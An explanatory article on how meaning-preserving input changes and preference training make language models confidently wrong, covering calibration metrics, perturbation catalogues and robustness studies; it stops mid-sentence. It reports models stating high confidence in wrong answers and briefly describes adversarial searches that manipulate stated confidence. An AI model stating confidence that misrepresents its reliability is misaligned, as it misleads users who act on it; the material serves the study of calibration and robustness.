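# Input changes that make language models confidently wrong, and how models are hardened against them

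## Confidence, calibration and structured perturbations

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. People who use a model to answer questions need correct answers, and they also need a way to judge when an answer is likely to be wrong. For that they use the model's confidence, which is the probability of being right that comes with an answer. Both the answer and the confidence can fail when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

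Here is an invented case, with one question in four versions.

| Version | Input | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15. How many minutes does the journey take? | 95 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | A train departs at 14:40 and gets in at 16:15. How many minutes is it under way? | 95 | 90% |
| Reformatted | DEPARTURE 14:40 / ARRIVAL 16:15 / JOURNEY TIME IN MINUTES? | 95 | 90% |
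| Irrelevant sentence added | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15. The restaurant car closes 20 minutes before arrival. How many minutes does the journey take? | 75 | 90% |

The journey takes 95 minutes in every row. The sentence about the restaurant car is a distractor, which is added text that does not affect the correct answer. The change in the model's answer from 95 to 75 is a flip. A user who acts on any answer with at least 80% confidence would act on the 75, because nothing in the last row shows that it is wrong. A wrong answer whose confidence meets the user's threshold for acting is a confident error.

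Real models change their answers after edits at least this small. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave Llama2-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a passage on differentiable functions and asked in six forms whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no. The output was "yes" for the original question, which was all in lower case, for the same question with a capital first letter, and for two paraphrases. It was "no" when the question had the capital but no question mark, and when it was all in capitals. Both edits that changed the original answer therefore corrected it.

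### Reading confidence from a language model

The most direct reading uses the token probabilities themselves. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the model's probability for the whole answer is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. A product of numbers below one shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a product of 0.68 and a length-normalised value of 0.88. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, list the lowest token probability and the average as common alternatives.

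All of these measure the model's probability for a particular string of words, which is not quite its probability for the claim those words express. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president, but the model splits its probability between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the entire answer is one letter.

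Verbal confidence is much easier to get. The user asks the model for a number or a phrase, such as "85%" or "almost certain", but the response depends on the form of the request. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) varied the request seven ways, using scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%, the words "probability", "certainty" and "confidence", and fixed lists of phrases that they converted to numbers. The confidences for the same answer had an average standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with about 0.01 when they reworded only the instruction to answer the question.

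Some individual cases were far from that small average. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model correctly identified the element with the symbol Ti under ten wordings of the instruction, but its verbal confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), a measure of a model's confidence in its own answer. After the model answers a question, a new prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated on their 2022 models, with most values near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

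Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement between its samples, without asking it how confident it is. They run the same input several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens and count how many answers agree. If seven of ten answers mean 95 minutes, the confidence in 95 minutes is 0.7. Counting requires a rule for which answers mean the same thing. Geng and colleagues describe a common one, two-way entailment, which groups two answers together if each implies the other. The method takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 1.0 in the wrong answer.

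Which of these methods a researcher can use depends on access to the model. Methods that use only the generated text, such as verbal confidence and agreement between samples, are called "black-box". Token probability and P(True) also need the model's token probabilities, so *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) classes P(True) as "white-box". These labels are a little coarse, because a company can make both methods possible by returning token probabilities with each reply, without releasing the model's weights, whereas a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) needs access to those activations.

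*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) notes that black-box methods also work on open models, while white-box methods have limited use on closed ones. But *Rewarding Doubt* reports that black-box methods generally achieve worse calibration than white-box ones.

### Calibration and how researchers score it

A confidence of 0.8 is only worth something if answers at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition formally. For a prediction $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$ and a true answer $Y$, perfect calibration means

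$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly, because a finite test contains few answers, or none, at any precise value of $p$. The usual approximation is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

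$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. In the first group 48 are right, an accuracy of 0.8, and in the second 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and has no gap on the second. ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

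ECE doesn't distinguish a bin where the model is overconfident from one where it is equally underconfident. It also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 with 0.6 confidence and gets 35 right. If each group has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in both bins, so ECE is 0.10. If all 100 answers share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, which is one reason to be cautious when comparing ECE values across papers.

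A worse problem is that ECE can be zero even when the confidence scores are useless. In the 100-answer example, 72 answers are right, so a system that ignored the questions and attached 0.72 to every answer would have an ECE of exactly zero. Those scores would not help a user pick out the doubtful answers.

The Brier score guards against this to some extent. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

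$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for stating $c$ is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $c = q$, so stating the true probability is the best policy. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because the uninformative constant scores as well on it as a perfect forecaster.

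AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold for acceptance falls from 1 to 0. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

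The running example has 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs and the same confidence in 960. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or 0.62, compared with 0.5 for chance.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
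| 0.8 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.00 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for all | 0.00 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 removes the overconfidence without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling does roughly this by dividing a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Only AUROC separates the constant guess from the other two rows by a wide margin.

A confidence estimator can score well on all three measures even if its confidence never changes after a flip. Xia and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a random difficulty, which set the chance that any one answer to it was right. A constant guess of 0.5 scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, as the argument above predicts. A second estimator used the difficulty of the question and ignored the answer, so it would give "95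 minutes" and "75 minutes" the same confidence. It still scored an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

Verbal confidence behaves rather like that estimator. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. On a scale where 0 means no response to a change of meaning, verbal confidence scored 0.03 to 0.08 across four sets of factual questions, while P(True) scored 0.18 to 0.28. The models were mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025, in the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The team tested GPT-4o with fewer methods and reported it separately, but it showed largely the same trends.

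A low score can be appropriate, because two different answers can both be wrong and deserve the same low confidence. The team therefore split the cases by whether the two groups of answers differed in correctness. P(True) scored 0.35 where they did and 0.23 where they did not, while verbal confidence scored nearly the same in both, at 0.089 and 0.084. The answers varied because of random sampling while the input stayed fixed, so the experiment supports only half of the pattern in the train example, namely that the answer can change from right to wrong while the stated confidence stays the same.

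### Structured perturbations

A structured perturbation is a change made to the input by a stated rule, such as "double some of the spaces" or "add a sentence on an unrelated subject", rather than arbitrary noise. Stating the rule lets others apply the same change. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, argues that "typos" may not mean the same edit in two different studies, and offers a software catalogue of 68 named perturbations in 11 families. With the same settings, every perturbation except the model-written rewrites gives identical results on each run.

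When studying confidence, the most important property of a perturbation is its effect on the correct answer. A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves the answer, and the information needed to reach it, unchanged. Paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting and added distractors are all meaning-preserving if done properly, and a reliable model should give the same answer with about the same confidence.

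Other perturbations remove the answer. Deleting the departure time from the train question, or changing the arrival to 13:15 on the same day, leaves no correct number of minutes. The model should then abstain by saying that the question has no answer as posed, or at least attach low confidence to its answer. Confidence should stay steady under the first kind of change but fall under this one, so a study that averages the two together measures very little.

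Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which leaves most questions answerable but can change which option is correct. Accuracy and calibration dropped markedly, and even their largest model was biased against choosing the new option.

Researchers also choose perturbations in different ways. Ackerman and colleagues tested only changes that occur in ordinary use: odd capitalisation, missing punctuation, typos from hitting a neighbouring key, paraphrases, and extra passages before or after the relevant one. In adversarial work, researchers search for the change that does the most harm. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, develops attacks aimed at the confidence a model states.

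A typing error that a user makes by accident can be identical to one that an algorithm picks from a thousand candidates. The failure rate on random errors estimates how often users will encounter failures, while the rate on selected errors is closer to a worst case and rises with the effort spent on the search.

Counting flips also takes care, because a perturbation can correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in a test of school science questions left average accuracy almost unchanged on every model, although about fifty answers changed on each. Ackerman and colleagues found that the standard measure, the fractional drop in performance, treats drops and gains unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while the reverse change counts as a gain of 700%, and the measure is undefined when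 a model gets the original question wrong but a variant right. They replaced it with a symmetric measure and reported both its absolute size and its signed average. The absolute values were clearly larger, as one would expect when answers change in both directions.

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

All of this depends on the perturbed question having the same meaning as the original. Doubling a space clearly doesn't change the meaning, but a paraphrase written by another language model might, so researchers use three kinds of checker to verify paraphrases.

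An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one passage implies another. Two texts count as equivalent if the model predicts that each implies the other, the same rule used to group sampled answers. A model judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Human annotators are the reference for both, but they are slow and expensive, so they mostly check a sample of the automatic verdicts.

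Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether short factual answers were correct and which of them shared a meaning, and they checked its judgments against two human annotators. On 200 judgments of correctness, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 93% and 90% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). The annotators also approved over 96% of its groupings by meaning.

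Judging whether two questions are the same is harder. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and perturbed text, and also measured edit distance, the amount of surface change, because approving nearly identical strings doesn't show that a model can judge sameness. The model accepted every pair in the formatting family, 74% of the word-level edits, and 15% of the edits that deliberately changed the content, so it could tell them apart to some degree. However, the pairs came from only six source texts, so the rates are best read as a trial of the method.

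In one of Tran's printed examples, the judge gave the verdict "same" for the input "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France". That verdict is hard to accept. The paper prints only the start of the rewrite, but it is hard to think of an ending that would make "Paris" the right answer.

A pair like that seriously distorts the results of a robustness study. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a paraphrasing tool turns ten of those 80 into different questions without anyone noticing. The model answers the ten new questions correctly too, but the scorer still uses the old answers and marks all ten wrong, so measured accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If the model was highly confident in those ten answers, as it should have been, the study also counts them as confident errors.

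Some designs reduce the risk of changing a question's meaning by leaving the question itself unedited. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction around it ("answer the question", "provide an answer to the question"). Depending on the dataset, between 64% and 88% of the ten wordings, including the default, led to an answer with the same meaning as the default's. The remaining wordings changed the answer even though the question stayed the same. However, a filter that allows only the safest edits will also discard legitimate paraphrases that differ a lot in wording, so a model tested on what remains may look more robust than it is.

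## When a changed input produces a confident error

A change to the input can affect the answer, the confidence or both. In the train example, the model originally answered correctly with 90% confidence, and the user's threshold was 80%. A change that preserves the meaning of that input has four possible outcomes.

| Answer after the change | Confidence after the change | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|
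| 95 (right) | 90% | Acts on a right answer |
| 95 (right) | 60% | Checks an answer that needed no checking |
| 75 (wrong) | 60% | Checks the answer and can catch the error |
| 75 (wrong) | 90% | Acts on a wrong answer |

Only the last row is a confident error. Confidence "holds" here if it stays at or above the threshold. If it falls from 98% to 85%, the user still acts on the wrong answer.

The model is equally wrong in both rows with 75, but only the confident error does harm. Training can turn confident errors into low-confidence ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to state calibrated confidence, it gave low confidence for most of its errors, with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

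### The 100 answers after rewording

The 100-answer example shows the same difference across many answers. Of the 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, 48 were right. Suppose someone rewords the questions and only 42 of those 60 answers are right, but their confidence is still 0.9 and the group at 0.6 doesn't change. The gap between confidence and accuracy in the 0.9 group doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, so ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.12.

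If confidence in that group had instead fallen to 0.7, the model would still have lost six right answers, but ECE would be zero because 42 out of 60 is exactly 70%.

| Case | Right, of 100 | ECE | Brier | Wrong answers above 0.8 | Right answers above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 72 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 12 | 48 |
| Reworded, confidence stays at 0.9 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 18 | 42 |
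| Reworded, confidence falls to 0.7 | 66 | 0.00 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect calibration would stop the user in the last row, who has a threshold of 0.8, from acting on any answer, including the 42 right ones. The model would be more useful if it lowered its confidence only on the answers that the rewording made wrong.

The rewording did not cause all 18 errors at 0.9 confidence, because the model made 12 such errors on the original questions. It may also have introduced more than six new ones while removing others, since six is only the net increase.

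### Three meanings of "exploits overconfidence"

The statement that a changed input "exploits overconfidence" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Overconfidence can let an error pass a check. The rewording makes the answer wrong, possibly for reasons unrelated to confidence, and the user acts on the answer because the model's confidence was too high. To test this, researchers count the wrong answers above the confidence threshold before and after the change, as in the table above.

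Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports results for six current models. Each model had to answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of synthetic financial documents. The folder held either only the documents with the answer or those documents among many irrelevant ones. With the small folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more, and 95% of them were right. With the full folder, it gave 81 such answers and 89% were right, but their average confidence fell only from 94.5 to 93.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was heavily overconfident with both folders. Its answers at 90 or more were right 83% of the time with the small folder and 81% with the full one, while their stated confidence averaged about 98 in both conditions.

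Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a confidence of 80 or more. That share is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered it to about 50%. The full folder also makes the documents harder to find, so the fall in accuracy reflects both failed searches and failed reading.

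A stronger claim is that overconfidence and fragility both come from the model's reliance on superficial cues, such as a word that usually goes with a particular answer. If so, the model is confident while the cue is present, whether or not its answer is right, and the answer changes when an edit disturbs the cue. To show this, researchers would have to alter a cue and see both the answer and the confidence respond, then train the model not to rely on the cue and see both improve. A correlation is not enough. For example, Jawad and Caragea (2026) find in *CaliDist* that answers which change under distractors are also more often wrong on the original prompt, but this could be due to either a shared cause or the difficulty of the questions.

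The phrase can also mean that an attacker manipulates the confidence itself. The evidence for this is a search that targets confidence and changes it more than random edits of the same size do. Without changing the answer, an attack could raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer, or lower its confidence in a right one until the user ignores it.

These claims lead to different defences. If errors are only passing a check, correcting the inflated confidence is enough. If confidence and answers both depend on a superficial cue, a correction fitted to ordinary questions may be wrong for changed ones, and even if it works, it won't fix the answers. If an attacker is searching for inputs that produce high confidence, a stricter threshold only raises the confidence the attacker has to reach.

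### Training past the point of zero error

In 2017, Guo and colleagues proposed an explanation for why image and document classifiers become overconfident. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as $p$ rises, even after the model has classified every training example correctly.

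Doubling a model's raw scores makes it more certain of its right and wrong answers alike, without changing any classification. If a model choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of $p = 0.9$, its loss is 0.105. Doubling the scores raises $p$ to 0.988 and cuts the loss to 0.012. On a test example that the model gets wrong, with $p = 0.1$ for the correct class, the same doubling lowers $p$ to 0.012 and raises the loss from 2.3 to 4.4.

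The team observed this divergence in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log-likelihood on test images got worse. ECE was also higher in deeper or wider networks, and in networks trained with a smaller penalty on large weights. The team wrote that they "cannot claim causality", which seems right, since most of these comparisons changed a design choice without testing the mechanism behind its effect.

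Newer classifiers did not continue the trend. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image models of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions (filters that scan an image patch by patch). Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference. Large capacity alone therefore does not lead to overconfidence, though a different form of the argument about the loss function applies to preference training.

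### Inputs far from the training data

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, instead studied inputs unlike anything in training. They started with random images, repeatedly altered them at random, and kept each new version that a classifier assigned to some category with higher confidence than before. After 200 rounds with a network that recognises handwritten digits, the images looked nothing like digits to a person, but the network classified them as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%.

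A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool. When the search altered pixels independently, median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 categories reached 99%. A search restricted to regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Those images often contained one distinctive feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

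This is clear evidence that a search can manipulate confidence, because the search maximised confidence. It is weaker evidence that correct answers are fragile, because the images had no correct answer. When the digit classifiers were retrained with the images under a label of their own, they recognised those images, but the search found new ones that fooled them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that some of this is built into a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. If one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.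 From then on the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The difference between the scores of any two classes then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. With two classes, equal constants and a difference of 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$, the leading class has a probability of 0.62. At $\alpha = 10$ the difference is 5 and the probability is 0.993. The theorem needs only a weak condition, that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, and it holds for almost every starting input.

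Temperature scaling cannot detect such cases, because dividing the scores by a constant only moves the point at which confidence becomes extreme. By contrast, the same paper shows that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training examples, give almost equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the data.

The theorem has little direct bearing on a reworded question. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that even images don't meet this condition, because pixel values have a maximum. Text can't be scaled up by multiplication, and current language models use attention and normalisation layers, which are not piecewise linear. A paraphrase is also usually ordinary text that resembles the training data. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, but it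 doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence to a familiar kind of question.

### High confidence with most of the question missing

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) provided evidence from text. They deleted words from questions one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal affected confidence least, and stopped before the answer changed. They tested a reading-comprehension model, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and one that answers questions about images. Most inputs shrank to one or two words, and confidence stayed about as high as before.

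In one case, the passage said that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the model was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was removed from the question first because the model's confidence depended on it least. The model's answer remained Stanford, and its confidence remained around 0.9, even after the question was cut to "Where did practice Super?"

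People could not do this. Their score fell from 81 to 32 on the shortened reading questions and from 76% to 41% on the questions about images.

The model's answer about the Broncos counts as correct, so an accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But if the team's name has so little influence, the model might well answer "Stanford University" with the same confidence when asked about the Panthers, which would be a confident error. This is the kind of evidence required to support the shared-cause claim, because the experiment removes part of the input and tracks both the answer and the confidence.

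Feng and colleagues also trained the models to be uncertain on the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same, and the reading model needed five words on average to keep its answer, up from 2.3. The models had learned to respond more to missing words. The length of the shortened inputs doesn't show whether their answers had also become more stable under rewording.

Superficial cues can be valid predictors on a benchmark. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, 2020) describes image classifiers that stayed confident with 95% of the pixels masked, when people could make out nothing in the rest. The remaining patterns were statistically valid, since they were enough for high accuracy on the test set. A model that relies on such patterns can therefore be accurate and well calibrated on the benchmark, and fail only on inputs where the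 patterns no longer predict the correct answer.

All of these experiments used small, specialised models that predate current language models. They show that a model can stay confident when its input has lost nearly all the relevant information, but the rates don't apply to current models.

### Preference training

Unlike those classifiers, language models go through post-training. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then post-train it by tuning it on example answers to instructions, and usually on preferences (pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one).

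The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, but that its calibration on the same questions was significantly worse afterward.

Tuning and the chat format are usually introduced together, so comparing two versions of a model can't separate their effects. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated them for six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families by testing each base model, the tuned model without its chat format, and the tuned model with it. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03.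 The increase in ECE from tuning ranged from 0.02 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.32 for the smallest Gemma model.

The models also assigned more confidence to an answer when the chat format presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The average difference was 0.16 with P(True) and 0.27 when the models chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

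ECE does not measure how many errors would score above a confidence threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these errors on 22,267 factual questions, using length-normalised token probability as the confidence measure and a threshold of 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers above that threshold.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Share of confident answers that are wrong, tuned |
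|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

A user who trusted answers with confidence above 0.95 would have been wrong about one time in 30 with the base models, and between one time in nine and one time in four with the tuned ones. The tuned models also made 14% to 24% more errors overall, but that increase is far too small to explain a tenfold rise in confident errors. In ten further samples, the tuned models repeated the same wrong name every time for 68.4% of their confident errors, so a check based on agreement between samples would miss those errors too.

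These figures need some caution because another experiment in the same paper gave counts of 92 and 924 for Qwen3-8B, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. That experiment also removed the chat format, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts only partly support this. Without the chat format, confident errors in the tuned LLaMA model fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. This removed most of the increase for LLaMA, about two thirds for Qwen and half for Mistral. Both teams find that tuning raises overconfidence even without the chat format, but they disagree about how much the format adds. This may be partly because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE on multiple-choice letters, while Huang and colleagues counted extreme confidence in free answers.

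Huang and colleagues also propose a mechanism, and it is close to the one from 2017. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the loss on a pair of answers is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap, even if the model has no knowledge that would support either answer.

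That argument gives the direction of the pressure but not its size, so the experiments matter more. The team repeated DPO on the same data with Mistral-7B. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a cap on the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy was unchanged. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of finished models, because only the cap differed. However, eight passes is a stress test, and on Qwen3-8B the gap did not grow out of control even without a cap.

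Other explanations could also be true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe earlier work in which the reward models that score answers during training favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. Grading can also encourage confident answers because, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

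### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely than that of other models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4), compared with 0.48 for the other models. The other models also rounded more, giving a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

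A model can be overconfident even when its confidence correlates highly with its accuracy. If its confidence is always 15 points too high, the correlation is still 1. The same study found that overconfidence varied with the questions and was common on logical reasoning and on detecting made-up content.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces part of reasoning models' continuing overconfidence to what happens before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good outputs. If a model nearly always states the same few high confidence values, reinforcement learning has few low values to reward.

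Measured overconfidence also depends heavily on how researchers ask a model to express its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number, usually choosing 5, the value for "certain".

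## Rewording, typing errors and changes of format

People reword questions, mistype them and paste them in odd layouts without meaning to ask anything different. The table shows seven such changes to the train question. The correct answer is 95 minutes in every row.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Lexical paraphrase (new words, same structure) | A train departs at 14:40 and gets in at 16:15. How many minutes does the trip last? |
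| Syntactic paraphrase (same words, new structure) | How many minutes does the journey take if a train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15? |
| Typing errors | A trsin leaves at 14:40 and arrivws at 16:15. How mant minutes does the journey take? |
| Split words | A tra in leaves at 14:40 and arri ves at 16:15. How many min utes does the journey take? |
| Padding with characters | """"" A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15. How many minutes does the journey take? """"" |
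| New delimiters and layout | Q :: A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15. :: How many minutes does the journey take? :: A |
| Reordered answer options | "A) 75 B) 95 C) 115" becomes "A) 95 B) 115 C) 75" |

Researchers usually produce paraphrases by instructing another language model to change either the vocabulary or the sentence structure. They use rule-based software to introduce typing errors and change the format. In *LANTERN*, for example, Kodavali and Singh (2026) mistyped, doubled or removed a letter in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question, which changed "dividend" to "diividend" in one question.

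Most of these edits don't stop a reader from understanding the text, but they change the sequence of tokens a model receives. Tran explains that a typing error can break a common word into fragments that seldom occur together in training text, and that padding shifts the position of every token after it. In Tran's examples, a doubled space added tokens, while swapping two easily confused words made a right answer wrong without changing the number of tokens.

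Reordering multiple-choice options keeps the question the same, as long as the scorer tracks the right answer's new position, but models still change their answers. Kodavali and Singh summarise two explanations from earlier work. A model may favour a position, such as the first option, or it may favour a label, giving the letter "A" a higher probability regardless of the option beside it. Shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place would distinguish the two biases, because a preference for a letter would follow that letter. Either bias matters most when the model is unsure. For example, a model that picks A whenever it is unsure would lose a lucky correct answer if the right option moved from A to C.

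Kodavali and Singh mainly tested the effect of replacing answer options, using open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised accuracy for most models on three of four benchmarks, while "All of the above" generally lowered it on two. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose "Cold atomic interstellar medium" but switched to "All of the above" when that was offered. The edit also moved the right answer from A to B, so it is unclear which change caused the switch.

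### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 15 kinds of changes to the input that preserve its meaning. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were commercial models released in 2025. The other six were open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science).

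An ordinary benchmark asks each question once, so a wrong answer could mean that the question is too hard or that the model stumbled over its wording. The team instead asked every question in every version and recorded $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one. Let $p_i$ be the share of the versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares over all $N$ questions. The variance of $Y$ is then the sum of two parts:

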